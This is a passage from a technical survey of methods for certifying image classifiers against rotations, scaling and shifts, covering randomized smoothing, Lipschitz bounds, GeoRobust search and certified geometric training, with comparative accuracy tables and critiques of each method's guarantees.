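Li and colleagues also call the distance on the left an interpolation error, but it differs from the one in Fischer and colleagues' method. It measures the difference between two copies of an image, each rotated once by a slightly different angle. Sampling more angles makes it as small as desired. Fischer and colleagues' error comes from rotating an image twice, and more angles don't reduce it because it depends on how much detail resampling destroys. On CIFAR10, their method had to allow for an average error of 0.34 per image, even after blurring, while TSS had to allow for about 0.05 with 556 angles between −10 and 10 degrees. TSS could therefore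 train its networks with much weaker noise, which probably explains much of their higher clean accuracy.

The distance bound is deterministic and covers every angle, so the guarantee is probabilistic only because the votes are sampled. Like DeepG, TSS needs the untransformed image.

*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) identifies a drawback of TSS for scaling. Shrinking an image loses more detail than enlarging it. A method that adds noise to the scale factor can account for this with an asymmetric distribution, but TSS cannot, because it adds no noise to that factor.

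### Bounding the distance between sampled angles

The third step has to cover infinitely many angles. For each sampled angle, let

$$g_i(\alpha)=\bigl\|T_\alpha(x)-T_{\alpha_i}(x)\bigr\|_2^2$$

be the squared distance to the image at $\alpha_i$. Between $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_{i+1}$, the program places $n$ further angles $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, again evenly spaced, and computes the squared distances to both ends. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for these functions, the squared distance to the nearer end is nowhere in the interval larger than

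$$M_i=\max_{1\le j<n}\min\left\{\frac{g_i(\gamma_j)+g_i(\gamma_{j+1})}{2},\;\frac{g_{i+1}(\gamma_j)+g_{i+1}(\gamma_{j+1})}{2}\right\}+L\,\frac{b-a}{(N-1)(n-1)}.$$

The fourth step uses the square root of the largest $M_i$ as its limit. The fraction after $L$ is the spacing of the fine angles. If a function has the values $u$ and $v$ at two points a distance $w$ apart, and its slope never exceeds $L$, it cannot rise above $(u+v)/2+Lw/2$ between them.

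The two levels save a lot of computation because only the $N$ coarse angles need a vote. At the fine angles, the program rotates the image and measures a distance without running the classifier. With $N$ = 556 and $n$ = 200, it measures distances at about 111,000 angles but runs the classifier at only 556. The bounds do not depend on the classifier, so a user can compute them once for a test set and reuse them for every classifier.

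For rotation, Li and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant

$$L=\max_{1\le i<N}\;\sum_{k}\sum_{p\in V}2\,d_p\cdot m_\Delta\cdot\overline m ,$$

with angles in radians. The sums run over the colour channels $k$ and over the set $V$ of pixels inside the largest circle that fits in the image. The distance of pixel $p$ from the centre is $d_p$. As the angle goes from $\alpha_i$ to $\alpha_{i+1}$, the source point of $p$ passes through one or more grid squares. The largest difference in brightness between the corners of any one of these squares is $m_\Delta$, and the brightest corner of all has the value $\overline m$. Pixels near the rim of a high-contrast photograph therefore contribute most.

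The product comes from bounding how fast a squared difference can change. The source point moves $d_p$ pixels per radian, the interpolated value changes by at most $\sqrt2\,m_\Delta$ per pixel of movement, and squaring multiplies the change by at most $2\overline m$. Multiplying these gives a factor of $2\sqrt2$, but the published constant has 2. The final bound still holds because the formula for $M_i$ adds $L$ times the full spacing when half the spacing would be enough, which more than makes up for the smaller constant.

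TSS blackens everything outside the circle, as Fischer and colleagues did with their vignette, because padding can make pixel values jump there. Outside the circle, a pixel's source point can leave the original image, and under the interpolation rule used here the pixel then turns black at once instead of fading. No Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump. The classifier blackens the same region of every image it receives, so the certificate also holds whether the corners of a rotated photograph contain black, mirrored pixels or new scenery from a camera.

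Shrinking an image brings its border into the frame, which also makes pixels turn black abruptly. This happens at a number of scale factors that is at most the image's width plus its height, or 64 for CIFAR10. The program lists these factors, samples densely enough that no interval contains more than one of them, and bounds the two sides of each jump separately. The certificate assumes black padding. For any other padding rule, Li and colleagues suggest first blackening the outer part of every image, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

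### How many votes a certificate takes

With 556 angles and up to 10,000 noisy copies of each, one CIFAR10 image could require 5.56 million runs of the network. *Progressive sampling* avoids most of them. Certification requires only that each radius exceed the distance bound, so the program draws the copies in batches, 256 at a time on CIFAR10, and moves on to the next angle as soon as the votes so far prove a large enough radius. If 10,000 copies are not enough at some angle, it immediately stops trying to certify the image.

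For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the noise level was 0.05. With a distance bound of 0.05, the true label must have a probability of only 84 percent at every angle. The program divides the allowed error of 0.1 percent among the 556 votes. Even with such a small share of the error for each vote, one unanimous batch of 256 runs is enough to prove a radius of 0.08, so an easy image takes about 142,000 runs, roughly a fortieth of the maximum.

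A looser distance bound quickly becomes expensive. Li and colleagues varied the number of angles for rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10 percent. The last two columns give certified accuracy:

| Coarse angles $N$ | Fine angles $n$ | Average distance bound | Time for the bound | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 s | 70.2% | 61.2% |
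| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 2.0 s | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.9 s | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.3 s | 0.0% | 3.4% |

The first two rows use the same coarse angles and so have the same true distances, which means most of the 0.131 is slack from the Lipschitz term. That slack matters because, at a noise level of 0.05, even 10,000 unanimous votes prove a radius of only 0.15. With a bound of 0.131, the true label needs a probability of 99.6 percent instead of 84 percent. Confirming the higher probability takes more votes, and the average certification time rises from 62 to 490 seconds. Stronger noise allows looser bounds but reduces clean accuracy, from 83.0 percent at a noise level of 0.05 to 79.6 percent at 0.12.

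The early stopping has a statistical flaw. The published pseudocode divides the allowed error among the angles but not among the repeated checks made on each angle as votes accumulate, and each check adds another chance of error. With up to 40 checks per angle, the probability of a false certificate can only be proved to be below 4 percent, not 0.1 percent. Dividing the allowed error by a further 40 would fix this with little downside, since one unanimous batch would still prove a radius of 0.076.

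### Results

Li and colleagues trained their base networks on images altered with the transformation and pixel noise used in the certificate. The transformations covered slightly more than the attack range, for example up to 35 degrees for a range of 30. They also penalised differences between a network's outputs for noisy copies of the same image. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

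The table covers 500 test images per dataset. Undefended networks of the same designs had clean accuracies of 98.6 percent on MNIST, 88.6 percent on CIFAR10 and 74.4 percent on ImageNet. The attacks tried 100 random starting parameters per image. One favoured parameters near the ends of the range, and the other moved each starting parameter step by step towards a higher loss. For shifts, only the first applied. The columns for attacked networks show the more damaging attack. Accuracies are percentages of all images:

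| Attack range | TSS, clean | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended, attacked | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 | 20 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 83.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 | 53 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±30° | 82.6 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 | 141 s |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 2,358 s |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 89.2 | 18 s |
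| CIFAR10, scaling ±30% | 79.8 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 42 s |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 1,201 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 8 pixels | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 10 s |
| CIFAR10, shift up to 20 pixels | 87.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 4.2 | 39 s |
| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 73.0 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 | 162 s |

For rotation, certified accuracy is within 1 percentage point of accuracy under attack on MNIST, within 6 on CIFAR10 and within 8 on ImageNet, so few images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The networks also keep some robustness beyond the range they were trained on. When Li and colleagues certified the CIFAR10 network for wider rotations, its certified accuracy fell from 63.6 percent at 30 degrees to 57.6 percent at 40 and 37.4 percent at 60.

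They compared these results with five earlier methods. A figure in brackets is the narrower range that a method faced. Its score over the full range can only be lower, hence the "≤" signs. All values are certified accuracies in percent:

| Attack range | TSS | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN | DistSPT | VeriVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4 | ≤85.8 (±30°) | ≤6.0 (±30°) | ≤92.5 | 82 | – |
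| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 62.5 | 20.2 | – | 37 | – |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 10.6 | 0.0 | ≤49.4 | 22 | – |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4 | – | – | – | 16 (random attack only) | – |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 97.2 | 85.0 | 16.4 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, shift up to 8 pixels | 99.6 | – | – | 98.8 | – | 98.8 |
| CIFAR10, shift up to 20 pixels | 80.8 | – | – | 65.0 | – | 65.0 |
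| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | – | – | 43.2 | – | 43.2 |

TSS has the highest figure in every row, but the rows compare different networks as well as different proof methods. For DeepG and intervals, Li and colleagues used the small networks that came with DeepG's code and allowed about 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR10 at 10 degrees, the certified share is 87.8 percent for DeepG and 70.6 out of 83.2, or 85 percent, for TSS. TSS therefore leads within 10 degrees because it can certify a deeper and more accurate network, not because its proofs succeed more often. At 30 degrees, its certified share is still 77 percent, whereas DeepG certifies almost nothing. However, Balunović and colleagues had attempted only 10 degrees on CIFAR10, so part of DeepG's drop may come from using a network that was not trained for larger angles.

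The Semantify-NN figures for rotation are upper bounds that Li and colleagues derived from published averages. If the average certified angle is 46.24 degrees, at most 46.24/50, or 92.5 percent, of the images can have been certified to 50 degrees. The certificates for those angles also ruled out only one wrong label per image. The DistSPT figures come from the variant that estimates the error separately for each test image.

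For shifts, VeriVis and Semantify-NN both amount to trying every whole-pixel shift, which gives an exact answer for the base network. The higher figures for TSS must therefore come from a vote over randomly shifted copies being more consistent than the network on its own, not from a tighter proof. Enumeration also needs fewer network evaluations, about 31,400 to cover every whole-pixel shift within a radius of 100 pixels, compared with 100,000 votes for the TSS certificate. Enumeration has no statistical error and works with black padding.

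### What the ImageNet certificates are worth

The 30.4 percent for rotations on ImageNet was the first substantial certified accuracy on the full dataset against an attacker who can choose any angle in the range. Certification took 39 minutes per image on a Tesla T4 graphics card, or almost two weeks for the 500 images.

Under the attacks tried, however, the undefended network did about as well, with 37.0 percent compared with 37.8 percent for TSS. It also classified 74.4 percent of unrotated photographs correctly, compared with 46.2 percent for TSS. Against scaling it did better, with 49.8 percent compared with 36.4 percent for TSS. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to do much harm even to an undefended network, while certification lowers clean accuracy.

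The undefended network has no certificate, so its 37.0 percent is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst rotation. Its accuracy fell from 47.8 percent with 10 random angles per image to 40.0 percent with 100, so a more thorough search might well bring it below 37 percent. The same increase lowered the TSS model's accuracy only from 40.2 to 37.8 percent, and no search can bring it below 30.4 percent, apart from the small chance of false certificates. For someone who mainly receives upright photographs, this guarantee is not worth losing 28 points of clean accuracy.

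Most of that loss comes from the noise. At a noise level of 0.25, clean accuracy was 55.6 percent but certified accuracy was only 9.8 percent. Raising the level to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy to 32.2 percent and raised certified accuracy to 20.0 percent. The table uses a level of 0.5. Denser sampling would tighten the distance bound and permit weaker noise, but it would lengthen a computation that already takes 39 minutes.

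The case for TSS improves when the attacker can also change the brightness. The smoothed classifier then adds a random brightness change, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, to the pixel noise. If $M$ is the distance bound for rotation and the attacker may change the brightness by up to $b_0$, the smallest radius must exceed

$$\sqrt{M^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}\,b_0^2}\,.$$

The bound $M$ for rotation alone also applies when brightness changes are added, so the program does not need to sample more angles. On ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20 percent, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 21.2 percent under attack. TSS had 36.8 percent accuracy under attack and 26.8 percent certified accuracy.

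Combining rotation with scaling is much harder, because neither is resolvable and the sampled parameters must form a grid. With 556 values for each, the program would have to hold about 309,000 votes per image instead of 556. Li and colleagues do not report certifying the two together. They certify rotation and scaling separately, and shifts only in whole pixels. DeepG had certified rotation, scaling and shearing together, but only over ranges of a few degrees and a few percent.

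## Sampling-based guarantees for more transformations and larger networks, since 2021

TSS can certify a new transformation only after someone has derived a distance bound for it by hand, and combining rotation with scaling makes its grid of sampled parameters too large. Several later methods avoid one or both of these obstacles. Some still smooth the classifier but change where the noise enters or how they compute the radius. Others leave the network unchanged and either estimate how often a random transformation causes a misclassification or search for the worst-case transformation. Their guarantees vary widely in strength, and some do not rule out the existence of an angle that causes a misclassification.

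### Adding the noise before a single interpolation

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, describe every geometric transformation as a *displacement field*, which lists how far the source point of each output pixel moves. One version of their method adds independent noise to every source point. The other adds noise to the transformation parameter and computes the displacements from the noisy value. If $s(\theta)$ stands for the source points at parameter $\theta$, and $I(x,s)$ for the image interpolated from $x$ at the points $s$, the smoothed score of label $i$ is

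$$\bar f_i(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\beta}\Bigl[f_i\bigl(I(x,\,s(\theta+\beta))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The attacker's parameter $\theta$ and the noise $\beta$ add together before interpolation, so the usual radius formula applies to any parameterized transformation, whether or not it is composable. Noise on six parameters covers every affine transformation, including any combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

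This removes the interpolation error from the proof, but the error still occurs in practice. A deployed classifier receives an image that the attacker's transformation has already resampled, and rotating it by a random angle resamples it again. The DeformRS certificate covers only cases where the program has the original image and applies the attacker's parameter and the noise in one step. In Fischer and colleagues' test of BaseSPT, such double resampling made the computed radius invalid for nearly half of the CIFAR10 images.

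Adding noise to every source point can certify robustness to deformations that a few parameters cannot describe, but only if they are slight. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared displacements. Shifting a 224-by-224 photograph by one pixel moves each of its 50,176 source points by one pixel, which is a distance of 224 by this measure. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is at most 3.8 times the noise level. Certifying this shift would therefore require a noise level of 59 pixels on every source point, which would make the image unrecognisable to any classifier. If the noise is added to the two shift parameters instead, the same shift is a distance of 1.

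On ImageNet, Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 39 percent for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. TSS reached only 30.4 percent, but its result is stronger because it covers rotations of up to 30 degrees and its certificate holds for the rotated image as the classifier receives it.

### Letting a network imitate the transformation

*GSmooth* keeps the second transformation in the proof, but replaces the real transformation with a neural network that imitates it. This surrogate learns from randomly generated examples to turn an image and a parameter into the transformed image. It can therefore handle effects for which nobody has a convenient formula, such as zoom blur. The surrogate has the form

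$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\bigl(A\theta+b+E(x)\bigr).$$

Here $E$ encodes the image as a list of numbers, $A\theta+b$ shifts this code by an amount that depends linearly on the parameter $\theta$, and $H$ turns the shifted code back into an image. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the parameter and separate noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to the code, then averages the base network's predictions.

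Suppose an attacker applies parameter $\xi$ and produces the image $y_\xi$. If the code of $y_\xi$ were exactly $E(x)+A\xi$, a second parameter would simply add to the first, and the transformation would be composable. The certificate charges for any deviation from this:

$$R=\frac{1}{2M}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),\qquad M=\max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\Bigl\|\frac{\partial E(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi}-A\Bigr\|^2}.$$

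Without deviation, $M$ is $1/\sigma_1$ and the formula reduces to the familiar one. Noise of 10 degrees and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a radius of 12.8 degrees. If the code deviates by 0.02 per degree and the noise on the code is 0.2, the radius falls to 9.1 degrees. More noise on the code would reduce this loss but make the images harder to classify.

The surrogate's error reduces the certified radius further. If the surrogate's output is always within a pixel distance $\varepsilon$ of the true transformed image, the radius for the real transformation is at least $R(1-a\varepsilon)$. The factor $a$ depends on how sensitive the surrogate's layers are, not on the classifier. With $a\varepsilon=0.1$, the certified radius falls from 9.1 degrees to 8.2.

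The weak point is that $\varepsilon$ has to hold at every parameter in the attack range, but the surrogate's error can be measured at only finitely many. *GSmooth* describes the effect as negligible in practice, but gives no values for $\varepsilon$ or $a$. The program also finds the maximum $M$ by numerical search, which can only underestimate it, so any error makes the certified radius too large. For rotation, TSS has a proven bound between its sampled angles, and GSmooth has nothing equivalent.

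The table gives certified accuracies in percent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes.

| Attack range | GSmooth | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 65.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rotation ±10° | 33.2 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±30% | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| MNIST, shift up to 8 pixels | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR10, shift up to 20 pixels | 82.2 | 80.8 |
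| CIFAR-100, shift up to 20 pixels | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR10, zoom blur | 44.6 | – |
| CIFAR10, rotational blur | 39.7 | – |

For rotation and scaling, the learned transformation scores a few points lower than TSS, which *GSmooth* attributes to the more elaborate bound that Li and colleagues derived by hand. The method is therefore useful mainly for effects that have no such bound. The paper gives no certification times. Under a rotation attack on CIFAR10, the smoothed classifier was right on 68.4 percent of images and an ordinary network on 65.4 percent. As with TSS on ImageNet, smoothing adds little measured robustness to a single small rotation. The gap is much larger for shifts, at 87.5 against 4.2 percent.

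### A numerical condition for compositions

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies compositions of resolvable transformations, such as a shift together with a change of brightness. The parameters of the composed transformations may combine in complicated ways, so a single radius describes the safe region poorly.

Let $h$ be the true label's share of the vote on the untransformed image. All other labels together start with $1-h$, and an attack can succeed only if they reach one half. Korzh and colleagues bound how fast their share $q$ can grow by a product $p(q)\,g(\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the attacker's current parameter. Adding this up along a path from the untransformed image to the attacker's final parameter gives the condition

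$$\int_{\text{path}} g(\beta)\,d\beta\;<\;\int_{1-h}^{1/2}\frac{dq}{p(q)}.$$

The left side grows as the attacker moves, and the right side is how far the attacker can move before the vote could change. For shifts with Gaussian noise, $g$ is 1 and the right side is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(h)$, the ordinary radius. Because the left side only grows along a path, a condition that holds at the end of the path also holds at every earlier point.

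For most compositions, $p$ and $g$ have no simple formula, so the program estimates them on a grid of parameter values. At each grid point, it draws random noise values and computes how quickly the probability of each resulting image rises as the attacker's parameter changes. Among classifiers that err on a fraction $q$ of the images, the most vulnerable one errs on those whose probability rises fastest. Sorting the draws by this rate and adding up the top ones therefore gives the worst growth rate for every $q$. The program does this once per transformation and reuses the result for all images.

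The certificates' stated confidence of 99.9 percent covers only the vote, not the estimates of $p$ and $g$. Korzh and colleagues calculate that keeping the error of the sampled distribution below 0.01 with that confidence takes about 38,000 draws, and keeping it below 0.001 takes about 3.8 million. They add that this does not bound the error of the inverse distribution, which the method also needs. A coarse grid can miss the largest growth rates and so make the right side of the condition too big. They found that the results settle as the grid becomes finer, which is reassuring but does not prove that the estimates are accurate.

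They tested 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 votes per image. Shifts are in pixels in each direction, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and certified accuracies are in percent:

| Attack range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Shift ±56 | 49 | 28 |
| Shift ±56, brightness ±0.2 | 46 | 2 |
| Shift ±25, contrast 0.8 to 1.2 | 9 | – |
| Shift ±15, contrast 0.8 to 1.2, brightness ±0.2 | 6 | – |
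| Shift ±3, blur 1 to 3, brightness ±0.1, contrast 0.95 to 1.05 | 20 | – |

For shifts alone, the two methods have the same radius formula, so a tighter theorem cannot explain the lead. Li and colleagues had reported 50.0 percent for all shifts within 100 pixels, a region that contains the whole square tested here, so the 28 percent must reflect different networks, noise or numbers of votes. The result for shifts with brightness changes is more interesting, but the same differences may affect that comparison. When contrast changes are added, the true label's share of the votes often falls below one half, and then the method cannot certify anything.

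For shifts, computing the bounds took 33 seconds and certifying the 500 images took 1,452 seconds, or about 3 seconds each. Adding brightness roughly doubled the time per image. The method cannot certify rotation because rotation is not resolvable.

### The chance that a random transformation fails

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) provides a weaker guarantee. It takes a distribution of transformations, for example rotation angles spread evenly between −10 and 10 degrees, and bounds the probability that a transformation drawn from it changes the label. The guarantee applies to the ordinary network, so predictions need no vote, and it requires no formula for the transformation.

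The network assigns each label a probability. Let $d$ be half the gap between the two most probable labels, and $Z$ the largest change in any label's probability under a random transformation. The label cannot change while $Z$ is below $d$. A Chernoff bound, a standard tool for limiting rare events, then gives

$$P(Z\ge d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[e^{tZ}\bigr]}{e^{td}}\qquad\text{for every } t>0,$$

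and the program looks for the $t$ that makes the right side smallest. If $d$ is 0.3 and the average of $e^{20Z}$ is 3, the probability of a changed label is at most $3/e^{6}$, or 0.7 percent. The program has to estimate the average from random transformations. A lucky sample can make it too low, so the bound is itself only probably correct.

A network with a small failure probability can still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the angle. Suppose it fails only between 4.00 and 4.01 degrees. A random angle from the 20-degree range lands there once in 2,000 draws on average, so a bound of one in a thousand is true, but an attacker who picks an angle in that interval succeeds every time. Engstrom and colleagues found harmful angles in similar scattered patches, although those were wide enough to see on a plot. The guarantee suits random disturbances, such as the vibration of a camera on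 its mount, provided the assumed distribution matches the real one.

Counting failures alone also gives a bound of this kind. If none of 10,000 random rotations changes the label, the true failure rate is below 0.07 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. The Chernoff bound also uses how close each rotation came to changing the label.

### Searching for the worst transformation

Another approach is to look directly for the worst transformation an attacker could pick. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) present GeoRobust, a program that searches combinations of rotation, scaling and shifts for the lowest margin. It needs only the network's outputs, so the network's size and design hardly matter.

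GeoRobust adapts DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993. It starts with the whole attack range as one box and computes the margin at the centre, which is the untransformed image. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides, computes the margin at each new centre, and chooses which boxes to cut next.

The choice has to balance boxes with a low margin at the centre against large boxes, where the margin could fall further away from the centre. Suppose a box has a margin of 0.5 at its centre and extends 0.5 units from there, while a smaller box has a margin of 0.3 and extends 1/6 of a unit. If the margin can fall by $K$ per unit, it could be as low as $0.5-0.5K$ in the first box and $0.3-K/6$ in the second, so the large box is more promising only if $K$ is above 0.6. Since $K$ is unknown, GeoRobust cuts every box that would be the most promising for some value of $K$. It also cuts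 promising runners-up of each size, because a graphics card can evaluate a batch of images in hardly more time than a single one.

The search stops after a preset number of rounds, evaluations or cuts. With $n$ parameters and $D$ cuts along each, it can take up to $3^{nD}$ evaluations, as many as a full grid. For four parameters and five cuts along each, that is about 3.5 billion evaluations, so in practice the search stops long before it has covered the full grid.

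GeoRobust took a few seconds on average per ImageNet photograph to find the worst transformation for a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, and found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust. Adding layers seemed to help more than widening them.

The published formula multiplies the cosine entries of the rotation matrix by the scaling factor but not the sine entries, and this affects what transformations the search covers. For example, a nominal rotation of 30 degrees with a scaling factor of 1.1 becomes a rotation of 27.7 degrees with a factor of 1.08.

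### What margins at sampled points can prove

Wang and colleagues claim "provable guarantees" for finding the worst combination and call GeoRobust an "anytime" verification, meaning that it gives a lower and an upper bound on the worst margin whenever it stops. They prove that the lowest margin found converges to the true minimum if the margin is a continuous function of the parameters. Every round splits at least one of the largest boxes, so all boxes eventually become as small as desired.

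When the search stops, a certificate must also cover the angles that were not tested. Suppose a program computes the margin at angles one degree apart and gets 0.5 every time. Every angle in between is within half a degree of a tested one. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8 per degree, it is at least 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 at all of them, and the label is safe. If the constant is 3, the margin could reach zero a sixth of a degree from a tested angle. Without a known constant, the tested margins don't guarantee the label at the angles in between.

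GeoRobust estimates the Lipschitz constant from the slopes between the points it has evaluated. In this example all those slopes are zero, so the estimated lower bound would be 0.5 even if the margin falls below zero between two tested angles. A slope between two points is never larger than the true Lipschitz constant but can be much smaller, so the estimated lower bound can be too high. DeepG and TSS avoid this problem because they need a Lipschitz constant only for the transformation, and they compute a valid one from the pixel values. GeoRobust would need a valid constant for the network as well. Finding the smallest such constant is computationally intractable in general, as Wang and colleagues note, and looser upper bounds for deep networks tend to be far too large for this kind of search.

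Other researchers disagree about how to classify such methods. Cohen and colleagues list "unsound methods" among the techniques that cannot give the deterministic guarantees they need for aircraft. They cite a later method, from *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025), but do not mention GeoRobust or explain their objection. By contrast, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) names GeoRobust alongside DeepG as a method that enables certification.

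The gap between convergence and a valid bound seems to prevent GeoRobust from certifying robustness. A negative margin proves that the network is not robust, but failing to find one after a thorough attack is only good evidence of robustness, not a certificate. The search can still complement a certified method by showing which of the uncertified images really fail.

### Certificates outside pixel space

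Two papers from 2026 certify changes in a network's internal representation instead of using pixel curves. Yang, Montague and colleagues study vision-language models, which turn images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. These models classify an image by picking the label whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding.

The user describes a change with two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane, and the method turns the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane from the first meaning towards the second. If $\varphi$ is the angle in the plane, the margin between any two labels has the form

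$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

so the program can solve exactly for the points where the label changes. In one example, the label remained "gyoza" for the first 77 percent of the way and then became "samosa".

This rotates a vector rather than a picture, and the proof does not establish that the embedding of a photograph turned by 10 degrees lies on or near the certified arc. The method can allow for a mismatch between texts and images, but the user has to assume its size. When Yang, Montague and colleagues compared the text-defined path with sequences of real aircraft photographs ordered by viewpoint, the share of the path on which the label held differed by 26.8 percentage points on average.

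Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use "geometric" in yet another sense. Their geometric perturbation is a small change to the latent code, the list of random numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over pictures generated from noisy copies of the code, and the usual Gaussian formula gives a radius in the space of codes.

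A distance in that space does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees or pixels, since one small step may change a bird's pose, colour and background together. The certificate covers the pictures the generator produces from nearby codes, which need not include a rotated version of a photograph. On a ten-class dataset, the smoothed classifiers classified every test image correctly at every noise level. However, all test images came from the generator, and the experiment included only those on which the two classifiers being compared already agreed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that results may differ for real images that the generator cannot produce.

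## Training networks to be certifiable, since 2022

DeepG's results on MNIST shifts showed that the number of images a deterministic verifier can certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. For small pixel changes, methods such as DiffAI had long used *certified training*, which penalises the network at every training step if the bounds on its output allow a wrong label. Nobody had trained networks this way with a deterministic geometric certificate, because computing the pixel bounds took too long.

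Training needs new bounds for every batch of images. Yang and colleagues found that the interval algorithm from Semantify-NN took 33 seconds to compute bounds for rotations of a batch of 256 MNIST images. At that rate, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take more than two hours, and the 85 passes in which they used such bounds would take over a week. Their algorithm, the *Fast Geometric Verifier* (FGV), takes 0.003 seconds per batch. It made possible *Certified Geometric Training* (CGT), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

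### Bounding all pixels at once

For each small piece of the attack range, FGV uses the interval arithmetic described earlier to compute an interval for the output pixel from a rectangle around the source point. The new part is how it organises this work for a graphics card.

A graphics card is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The source rectangles of different pixels touch different numbers of grid squares, so a program that looks up the nearby original pixels needs different steps for each output pixel. FGV avoids the lookup by computing a weight interval for every pair of an output pixel and an original pixel. The weight is exactly zero when the original pixel is out of reach of the source rectangle, which is typically the case for more than 99 percent of the pairs. FGV stores the remaining weights, along with the row and column of each original pixel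 and the number of weights for each output pixel. To bound an image, it multiplies the stored weights by the pixel values and adds up the products for each output pixel.

The weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image and colour channel in a batch.

Yang and colleagues work through an example in which a 3-by-3 image is enlarged or shrunk by up to 2 percent. The source point of the top left pixel lies between 0.98 and 1.02 pixels from the centre, both horizontally and vertically. The original top left pixel therefore has a weight between 0.96 and 1. Its two neighbours have weights of at most 0.02 each, and the middle pixel has a weight of at most 0.0004. If these pixels have values of 0.55, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49, in that order, the interval for the output pixel runs from 0.53 to 0.57.

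The true value never exceeds 0.55. The upper limit is higher because, as in the earlier rotation example, it combines weights that no single parameter value produces. FGV omits the step in Singh and colleagues' method that would cap the interval at 0.55, the value of the brightest of the four pixels.

The number of pairs grows with the fourth power of the image width, from about 615,000 for MNIST to 2.5 billion for a photograph 224 pixels wide. Storing two limits for each pair in such a photograph would take about 20 gigabytes, so FGV would probably have to process ImageNet photographs in portions.

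### Why very small pieces make loose bounds adequate

In the scaling example, the interval is about twice as wide as the pixel's true range. Both widths shrink roughly in proportion to the piece, so halving the piece makes up for the looseness. Splitting can therefore substitute for tighter intervals if each piece can be processed quickly enough.

FGV also passes the intervals through the network with interval arithmetic, which takes little more computation than classifying an image. In the published timings, each piece takes about 1.5 microseconds per MNIST image and 5 microseconds per CIFAR10 image when thousands of images share the graphics card. Yang and colleagues used 240 pieces for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees each for CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. The widest pixel interval in a CIFAR10 piece was typically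 0.00017, less than a twentieth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Cohen and colleagues later certified the same CIFAR10 network with linear bounds and reached practically the same certified accuracy with only 1,600 pieces. On this network, then, the looser intervals require more pieces but hardly change how many images are certified. On networks without this kind of training, they found that FGV's certified accuracy levels off well below that of linear bounds, however small the pieces.

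### Putting the certificate into the loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that is small when the true label's score is well above the others. CGT adds a second loss computed from the *worst-case scores*, which are the lower limit for the true label and the upper limits for all the wrong ones. If the true label still has the highest of these scores, the piece is certified.

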